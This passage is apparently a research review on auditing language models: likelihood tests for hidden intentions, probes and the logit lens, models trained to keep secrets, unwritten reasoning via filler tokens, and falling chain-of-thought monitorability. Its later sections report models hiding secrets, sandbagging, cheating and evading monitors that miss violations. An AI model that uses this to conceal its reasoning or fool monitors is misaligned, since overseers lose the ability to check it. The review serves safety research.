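In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used entropy to decide which reasoning steps a model doesn't need. They added up the token entropies in each step, replaced the 80% of steps that had the lowest totals with a marker, and made the model answer immediately from what was left. Low-entropy steps tend to be short, so this removed less than half of the tokens.

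| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.5% → 80.8% | 88.2% → 88.2% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 35.7% → 35.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.6% → 84.0% | 84.4% → 82.2% | 65.5% → 58.6% | 58.6% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5% → 94.4% | 91.4% → 91.1% | 79.3% → 81.5% | 76.9% → 76.0% |
| Tokens removed | 1–16% | 27–31% | 36–45% | 37–41% |

The larger losses on AIME amount to two problems each. Two much bigger collections give a better estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on about 40,000 problems and by 1.1 points on about 90,000.

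Pruning a finished chain of thought saves little computation, because the model has already generated it. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same model to skip steps during generation. The trained model used 57% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, with an accuracy of 57.1%.

They justify the method with an upper bound. The mutual information between a step and the answer, given all the other steps, cannot exceed the step's entropy given the steps before it. This is the average version of the surprisal limit in the previous section, and it has the same weakness, since a model may still need a predictable step.

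Li and colleagues compared removing low-entropy steps with removing random steps on only 50 problems. Accuracy held until they had removed 80% of the low-entropy steps, but started to fall when they had removed 40% of steps at random. These percentages overstate the advantage of using entropy, because accuracy began to fall after roughly the same amount of text was removed. 80% of the low-entropy steps contain about 40% of the tokens, and 40% of random steps contain the same share on average.

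*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) made the comparison at equal token counts with six models from three families. On AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, all six models did worse with the high-entropy sentences, which Li and colleagues' method keeps, than with random ones. Keeping the low-entropy sentences was usually no better than keeping random ones. The study did not include the R1 models and left no markers in place of the missing text, so it is not an exact replication, but it removes most of the evidence that entropy identifies redundant steps. Long chains of thought probably repeat their main results often enough for a random selection to contain them.

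Among single tokens, keeping those with low entropy seemed to help on mathematics, but mainly because digits tend to have low entropy. When the kept tokens also retained their internal activations from the full text, numbers alone, about 9% of the tokens, preserved 90% of the original accuracy on AIME 2025. A random selection needed 32% of the tokens to do the same. Those activations carry information from the deleted text, and without them numbers were not enough. On graduate-level science questions, no selection clearly beat a random one.

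These findings agree with the causal tests, where calculations mattered most when the model had to answer immediately. Pruning experiments also force an immediate answer, so they favour text that contains results, and this text is often predictable. They can't show whether the model would have reached those results without the less predictable steps before them, such as plans.

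## Reading likelihoods and activations instead of sampled text

A sampled response shows only which tokens the model drew. An auditor with access to probabilities can also calculate how likely that response would have been under different hidden instructions, and one with access to activations can look for information that the model never wrote down. Finding such information doesn't show that the model uses it, so some researchers also change the activations and check whether the output changes.

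### Testing for hidden instructions

Suppose an auditor has a response x to a question q, and two hypotheses, A and B, about the model's hidden instructions. The log-likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = ln P(x | A, q) − ln P(x | B, q),

and a positive value favours A. The ratio adds up small differences over all the tokens of a response, and ratios from independent responses add up too. If 30 responses each favour A by 0.1 nats, the total is 3 nats, which makes A about 20 times as likely relative to B as it was before. Liu and colleagues' preference gap, which they used to rank number sequences, is a similar calculation.

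In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) had the chat version of Olmo 3 7B answer 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. One system prompt described the model as secretly wanting to harm the user but having no opportunity to do so, and instructed it to act helpful, harmless and honest. For comparison, the model also answered without this prompt. Filters removed answers that contained suspicious words or that a judge model rated harmful or unusual.

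Amram then scored the answers with Olmo's base model, the version from before chat training. Each answer appeared in a transcript under one of two headers, which described either an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user or one that simply replied to messages. As a baseline, two chat models received both system prompts and had to identify which assistant had written each answer.

The table gives the AUC for sets of 30 responses. The AUC is the probability that a random set from the first source scores higher than one from the second, so guessing gives 0.5.

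| Comparison | Base model's likelihoods | Olmo chat model as classifier | GPT-4.1 as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt, text | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Love of owls or trains, numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls or eagles, numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Love of owls or eagles, text | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

A single number sequence gave an AUC of only 0.62 for distinguishing owls from trains. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, combining 30 such sequences would give 0.95, so adding up weak evidence explains the high figure in the table.

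The classifiers sometimes had useful information even when they scored badly. They scored 0.02 and 0.21 at distinguishing number sequences written by an owl-loving model from those written by a model with no prompt. The first classifier separated the two kinds of sequence almost perfectly but matched them to the wrong prompts, so reversing its verdicts would have given 0.98, compared with 0.70 for the base model. An auditor without labelled examples would not know to reverse them.

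To find out how much evidence the responses contain, Amram also scored them with the chat model that wrote them, using the real system prompts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same responses can detect more cases at the same false-alarm rate, apart from the effect of the filters. In a test with six possible prompts, this method identified every hidden intention from ten answers. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The base model was right 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with thirty, so it misses much of the available evidence.

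The base model received only the sampled text, so that text contained all of this evidence. But the evidence was spread too thinly for a human reader or a prompted classifier to recognise.

Models from other families can also detect the signal. The Qwen base model scored 0.82 on Olmo's secret-harm answers, while the Qwen chat model scored 0.61, even with the exact system prompts. Traits barely transfer between different families when one model trains on another's output. Amram suggests that detecting a signal requires less similarity between models than learning from it, because a small shared component can add up over many answers.

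### What the likelihood test detects

The secret-harm result is less specific than it looks. A header mentioning only an unspecified hidden intention separated the secret-harm answers from the no-prompt answers just as well (AUC 0.95). It also gave an AUC of 1.00 for text answers by a model that had openly received instructions to love owls, although that model had no hidden intention. A generic header thus mostly detects that the model had some special prompt.

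The comparison between two secret desires, to harm the user or to become the user's closest friend, is better evidence because both prompts have the same structure. The base model had an AUC of 0.88 on these text answers, compared with 0.64 for the better classifier, but only 0.52 on number sequences, no better than chance. The headers also had to be fairly exact. When they described the hidden intention only as harmful or benevolent, the AUC fell to 0.56–0.61 for Olmo, though it was 0.79–0.88 for Qwen.

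A detectable intention also does not necessarily affect behavior. The secret prompt evidently changed how the model worded its answers, but on questions that gave it an easy opportunity to do harm, 5.8% of its answers were harmful both with and without the prompt. Students trained on the secret-harm answers still carried a detectable signal but were no more harmful than control students.

An audit would usually be harder than these experiments, because Amram's models received their intentions in a system prompt rather than through training, and the auditor already had a list of candidate prompts. The raw ratio also overstates the evidence. Amram could correct this by sampling the audited model under each hypothesis, but not by using a different model.

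### Measuring effects too weak to count

Probabilities can also reveal effects that would rarely show up in samples. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, use them to check whether a company has trained a model on customers' private documents. Their audit has three steps:

1. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker. When the marker is present, the auditor gives better feedback to responses with an odd pattern, such as a particular string of emojis.
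2. If the company uses the documents and the feedback in reinforcement learning, the marker should make the pattern slightly more likely in the new model.
3. The auditor takes new documents and compares the log-probability of the pattern with and without the marker. The score is the average difference.

With planted examples making up 1% of the training data, the score was about 0.08 nats, so the marker raised the pattern's probability by about 8%. Suppose the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.108%. An auditor who counted patterns in sampled responses would need more than a million responses with the marker and as many without it to see a difference of two standard errors. Chen and colleagues score probabilities instead because log-probabilities give the change for each pair of documents directly, leaving only the noise from differences between documents.

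The experiment used 100 models trained on one dataset, half of them with the documents. The audit had an AUC of 0.76 and caught 67% of the violations at a false-alarm rate of 10%, though the interval around that 67% is wide, from 33% to 77%. If only one company in ten broke the rules, more than half of the violations the audit flagged would be false alarms. Without planted examples in the training data, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so the planted examples caused the difference.

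A token's probability determines how often the model samples it, so these small shifts affect behaviour. However, the method needs access to log-probabilities, which many providers restrict.

### The logit lens and probes

Activations are harder to interpret, because later layers may use, ignore or overwrite what an earlier layer contains. The logit lens treats the hidden state at a middle layer as if it were the final one. It applies the model's last normalisation step and then the unembedding matrix:

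probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W × norm(h_ℓ)).

In the five-token model from the section on mathematical results, without normalisation, a middle-layer state of (0, 3) would give C a probability of 87%. If later layers changed the state to (2, 1), the model would write C only 0.59% of the time. The lens would show that C was prominent inside the model, but not whether it influenced the output.

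Researchers also commonly use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from activations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) cites earlier studies in which probes were highly accurate for properties the model did not need for its task. A probe can also infer the property from the prompt when the activations do not already represent it directly. Useful controls include training the probe on random labels and comparing it with a classifier given only the text.

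### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while refusing to reveal it:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The word does not appear in their training data.
- The user-gender models give answers that suit a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.
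- The side-constraint model follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, without disclosing it.

The training data included attempts to extract the secret. For the Taboo and user-gender models, it also included ten times as much unrelated chat. An earlier draft left out this chat, and training biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that internal methods worked unrealistically well on Taboo.

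A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret from a response and any extra information the researchers provided. With ordinary questions, tokens from the logit lens improved its guesses in most settings. Tokens from the model before its secret training helped only with the side constraint, because that model could already decode some Base64. This control shows that the lens detected something the secret training had added.

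When the auditor asked for the secret directly, black-box methods, which use only text, did better than white-box methods, which read activations. Some black-box methods started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Others had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on user gender and the side constraint. White-box methods may have helped less because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain it. All the methods did poorly on Taboo, where training strongly suppressed the English word. Starting the model's reply and also asking for the word in another language worked better.

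The models used their secrets. For example, the user-gender models chose the right answer to questions that depended on the user's gender. But the researchers did not remove the signals they found with the lens, so it is unclear whether those signals produced the answers.

More recent white-box methods perform better. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The resulting oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time and scored 59% on the side constraint, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier white-box methods. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The oracles trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned the secrets during training. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned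 oracles can fail to detect particular concepts, so failing to find a secret is weak evidence that there is none.

Models also fail to express some facts that they were not trained to hide. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model's internal states can rank the correct answer highest even though the model systematically fails to give it.

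### Paths the model did not take

Bigelow and colleagues' method for finding forks in a response takes millions of tokens of sampling for each response. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B could give the same information more cheaply. They trained a probe to predict the distribution of final answers at each token, and measured its error as a KL divergence:

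| Source of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |
| Hidden states of Gemma 2 2B reading the same text | 0.19 |
| Always predicting the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Giving every answer the same probability | 1.53 |

The comparison with Gemma is a good control because Gemma had access only to the text. Gemma's states account for about nine-tenths of the improvement over always predicting the most common answer. The rest may be information that only Llama had, as the researchers suggest, or Llama, the larger model, may encode the text better. The researchers tested only ten problems, and the training and test tokens apparently came from the same responses, which makes prediction easier.

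In another experiment, Zur and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer. They averaged its activations over 500 responses that ended in that answer and over 500 that ended in a different one, subtracted the second average from the first, and added the result to the model's activations as it wrote. In a problem about the sale of a book, steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, often worked until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never worked after that. Steering success correlated with the answer's original probability, with a correlation of 0.57 in this problem and an average of 0.64 over four problems.

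The researchers conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain. But "loss" was already in the text by then, and any sensible continuation would have to account for it. The steering vectors also came from late in the responses, where the final answer had probably already appeared. The vectors may therefore have inserted the answer itself instead of strengthening an alternative the model already represented.

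Results from artificial tasks are mixed. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information hidden states contain about correct paths the model did not choose, relative to unrelated decoys. The ratio was 7.6 on a short path-finding task and 1.45 on a longer one.

Sion used stricter controls and found no evidence that models represent unchosen paths. A probe specified in advance scored 2.0% on matched pairs of problems, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice. A follow-up revealed a possible shortcut, because a probe that can tell which of two candidate paths the model will choose can identify the other by elimination. Sion then built pairs of problems with the same choice and identical internal vectors for the candidate paths, but with a different unchosen path leading onwards. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly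 better than chance. It detected known signals in tests, but Sion does not treat the result as proof that models never represent such paths.

### Which reasoning steps matter

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* identifies important steps by deleting steps instead of resampling them. The study took correct solutions to mathematics problems from five models and cut each one off at the first point where the model could answer reliably. It then deleted steps for as long as the model still gave the right answer in at least four of five attempts. On average, 17–30% of the steps in the truncated solutions were important.

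A probe on a step's activations could tell important steps from removable ones about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the solution as text, was right at most 60% of the time, even though it had access to later steps and a step's activations cannot contain anything from them. The probe had trained on labelled steps and Gemini had not, so a small text model trained on the same labels is a fairer comparison. That model also did worse than the probe.

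The researchers used the models' internal gradients to decide which steps to try deleting first, so the probe might have learned to predict the gradients instead of the steps' importance. But when they deleted steps in random order and trained new probes on the resulting labels, accuracy was still 75–83%. With random labels, accuracy fell to 50%.

Activations from a different model that read the same solution predicted the labels just as well. That model had only the text, so the text must contain enough information to predict importance, and the experiment doesn't show that sampling discarded this information. Activations make the information easy for a small probe to extract.

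It also doesn't show that models use a representation of importance. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the probe's weights, the resulting tokens had no clear meaning. The internal signals helped only modestly with shortening solutions. They left fewer steps than random deletion in nine of ten comparisons, usually by two to four percentage points. Gemini's rankings left more steps than random deletion in all ten.

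### Sub-answers that appear during the chain

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested both what a probe could decode and what the model used. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the model solved by writing out each step. They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer to read each variable's value. The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. The last row is for a version of the problem with an extra sum that the answer did not need.

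| Value | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A, the final answer | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| B, a sub-answer | 50.5% | 100% |
| C, not needed | 43.7% | 23.7% |

The model therefore seems to compute the values it needs as it writes, usually a few tokens before each one appears in the text. All nine models tested showed this pattern. The training and test problems used different sums, so the probes could not memorise the results.

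To test whether the model used these values, Kudo and colleagues applied activation patching. They ran the model on a second problem with different numbers and copied its hidden states for one equation into the first run, four layers at a time. If the first run then produced the second problem's answer, the copied states must have influenced it. Patching often changed the answer when the states came from the chain of thought, especially from its latest relevant equation, but rarely when they came from the question.

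The difference between what a probe could decode and what the model used was clearest for B. A probe could read B's value about half the time before the chain of thought began, yet replacing the hidden states for "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on whether Qwen later wrote "B = 5". The replacement had a weak effect in some other model families.

Patching in the hidden states from a place where the model has written "6" to a place where it has written "5" is much like changing the digit. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on the chain, but not that the hidden states contain anything useful beyond its text. The problems were also artificial, and Kudo and colleagues note that on questions a model can answer from factual knowledge, other researchers could predict the final answer before the chain began.

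Other patching experiments suggest that hidden states can contain information that the text does not. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and colleagues took hidden states from chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer and copied them into another run, where they could produce the correct answer. The model could evidently use this information, though its original answer did not reflect it.

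## How much reasoning needs to be written down

If hidden states can contain information that the text does not, a model may be able to do some of its reasoning without writing it down. A written chain of thought could help in several ways. Each extra token gives the model more computation, the familiar format of worked reasoning may itself improve the answer, and the content gives later steps results to build on. Researchers have separated these by changing what the model writes before its answer:

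| Text before the answer | Extra computation | Format of reasoning | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Filler tokens, such as dots | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning about a different problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning about this problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Filler tokens

Dots did not help the chat model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023. But in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a model can learn to use them. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether a list of digit strings contains three whose digits in each position sum to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

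With 12 strings of three digits, models that had to answer immediately were right 66% of the time, close to chance, even after five times as much training. With dots before the answer, the model was always right. It computes a hidden state at every dot, so it can add different pairs of strings at different dots in parallel. A later layer can then check whether a third string completes any of the sums.

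To learn this, the model needed examples of a method that can run in parallel, so half of its training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 strings. Other models were trained on examples in which each step depended on the result of an earlier one, and they failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

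Dots also can't replace every kind of reasoning. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information only moves up through them. The last layer's result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it down as a token. More dots let a model do more things at once, but not a longer series of steps that depend on each other. A transformer with a polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, while a long enough chain of thought can take it beyond that class. Tracking the result of a long series of swaps is a standard example of a problem thought to be outside TC⁰.

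Some recent models benefit from filler without any training for it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models on questions that they had to answer without written reasoning:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% | 72% | – | – |
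| Sum of two facts (two atomic numbers) | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of a name that takes two steps to find | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

The researchers tried several lengths of filler, which slightly favours the filler columns, but every length helped on the equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because tokens can attend only to earlier text.

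The effect is not universal, since a large Qwen model gained little on one task and nothing on addition, but it does extend to reasoning models. When Kimi K2.5 wrote 25 counting tokens of its own instead of reasoning in words, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8%. Brauer and colleagues also cite Greenblatt's result that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

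Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the dots. In the sums of two facts, the first fact appeared at early dots, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were usually there but the total was not. The researchers then copied the activations at 100 dots from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token. The answer therefore depends on what the model computes at the dots, although the model gave the first question's answer only 13% of the time.

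An observer with access to activations can read much of this hidden work. One program ranked tokens from the logit lens and used a language model to interpret the list. It recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases without labelled examples. But the intermediate values in these tasks are short and well defined, and a plan or a motive would be harder to recognise in a list of tokens.

### Training on reasoning about the wrong problem

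In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning that had the usual format but was irrelevant to the problem. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Each normal training example contained a maze, a trace of A* (a standard search algorithm) solving it, and the resulting path. The trace lists the cells the algorithm considers and their costs, so a program can check every line. In the "swapped" data, each maze came with its own correct path but the trace from a different maze.

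The table gives the share of mazes the models solved. The caves come from a random-walk generator that the researchers did not use for training.

| Training mazes | Training traces | New mazes of the same kind | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
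| With randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Irrelevant traces helped at least as much as correct ones, even though the models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid one. The researchers report largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model. So on this task, a model can gain from intermediate tokens without learning to write correct reasoning.

Models trained on correct traces may still use them. When the researchers swapped a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered only as the share grew. If the model never used the traces' content, a few wrong ones should do little harm. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Reliance on the trace might also explain the poor results in unfamiliar mazes, because an error in a long trace can mislead a model that uses it but not one that has learned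 to disregard it.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of format and computation, since a swapped trace supplies both. Training another model on an equal number of dots would help separate them. The answer itself is a written series of moves, and the model can use each move to choose the next, so even the models trained on swapped traces did some of their work in relevant text.

The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to further train the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with randomly placed walls. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

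### What frontier models can do without writing

No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing a chain of thought. Researchers can express it as the time a person would need for the hardest problems the model solves this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measured it with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

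These times estimate difficulty and do not measure the model's computation. A student spends part of the 40 minutes writing and following dead ends, and a model that recognises the type of problem may skip most of that. Still, a nearly sevenfold increase is far larger than the gains from filler tokens would suggest.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider decline in the properties that make AI systems easy to oversee. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

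A month earlier, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They tracked no-CoT capability and controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. They found that no-CoT capability improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

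Perplexity falls as a model predicts text better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent OpenAI model that produced major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms per token, the average probability (geometric mean) that the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

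The link with unwritten reasoning is plausible because much text states a result without the working, and a model can predict such text well only if it does the working before it writes the next token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models' perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the models that developers build from them. The post calls OpenAI's measurements no-CoT time horizons, so they too appear to use human working time as the scale. A correlation across models can't show which change produced the ability, because perplexity usually falls after developers have made several changes at once, such as using a larger network, more data and a better design.

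Architecture could more directly affect how much reasoning a model needs to write down. The same post cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times for each token. Looping would allow a longer series of dependent steps before the model has to write anything, which filler tokens cannot do. If the report is right, some of Astra's jump from 6 to 40 minutes may come from this design instead of from better prediction.

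Models have also become much better at changing their reasoning when instructed (controllability). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests on more than 13,000 tasks. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 modified its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. According to 凤凰网, AISI saw a similar trend when it asked models to leave out specified content, but models still struggled to do so consistently in reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words.

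Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, although they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. A high no-CoT capability shows that a model could leave its reasoning unwritten, but the model may write it down anyway. Controllability tests show how well a model can control its reasoning when asked, but AISI has no figures on how often such control occurs in ordinary use. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better at avoiding monitoring. However, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests.

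### How much a monitor learns from the chain of thought

Monitorability can also be measured directly, by giving a monitor (usually another language model) the evidence and checking its verdicts. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes three kinds of test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes them:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether that change influenced the answer.
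- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solution methods, and ask which one the model used.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the response has some property that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

The monitor's score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positives and clears 90% of negatives scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

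Monitors that read the chain of thought did better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor, including when researchers got the same model to write more by raising its reasoning effort. Most of the frontier models in the study were fairly monitorable, but monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had relied on a hint, also helped, mainly when the monitor could read the new chain of thought as well as the reply.

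This evidence is compatible with the maze experiments, because a chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete or valid derivation to contain the information a monitor needs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the computation. But length alone doesn't guarantee that a chain of thought is informative. On an unfamiliar kind of maze, the length of the traces from Valmeekam and colleagues' model had almost no correlation with the difficulty of the problem (0.02).

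Model size matters too. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller one with high reasoning effort could often match a larger one with low effort and be easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The finding fits the results on no-CoT capability, since a model that can do less within a single pass has to write more. But OpenAI trained each size only once, and one model was clearly off the trend.

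In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Guan and colleagues traced an apparent late drop on one test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) to noise. They had estimated the effect of each intervention from 30 responses with it and 30 without. If an intervention has no effect and the behaviour occurs half the time, the measured difference has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so it will often be positive by chance. The monitor then gets a low score for missing an influence that did not exist.

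Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the responses to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. After about step 600 of the run, this correction left too few problems to report a score. False cliff tokens arose in a similar way, when researchers selected large changes from many noisy estimates.

The original study covered models up to GPT-5 Thinking, and its results may not hold for later ones. According to Financial Express, OpenAI describes a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible explanations in the chain of thought may have led it to miss more violations,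 but OpenAI has not given a reason or said how many records the test included.

The score weighs missed violations and false alarms equally, and a monitor that flags less may raise fewer false alarms. But a monitor that misses 51% of violations cannot have a g-mean² above 0.49, even with no false alarms. The monitor that saw only actions would score higher than that unless it wrongly flagged about 40% or more of the harmless records.
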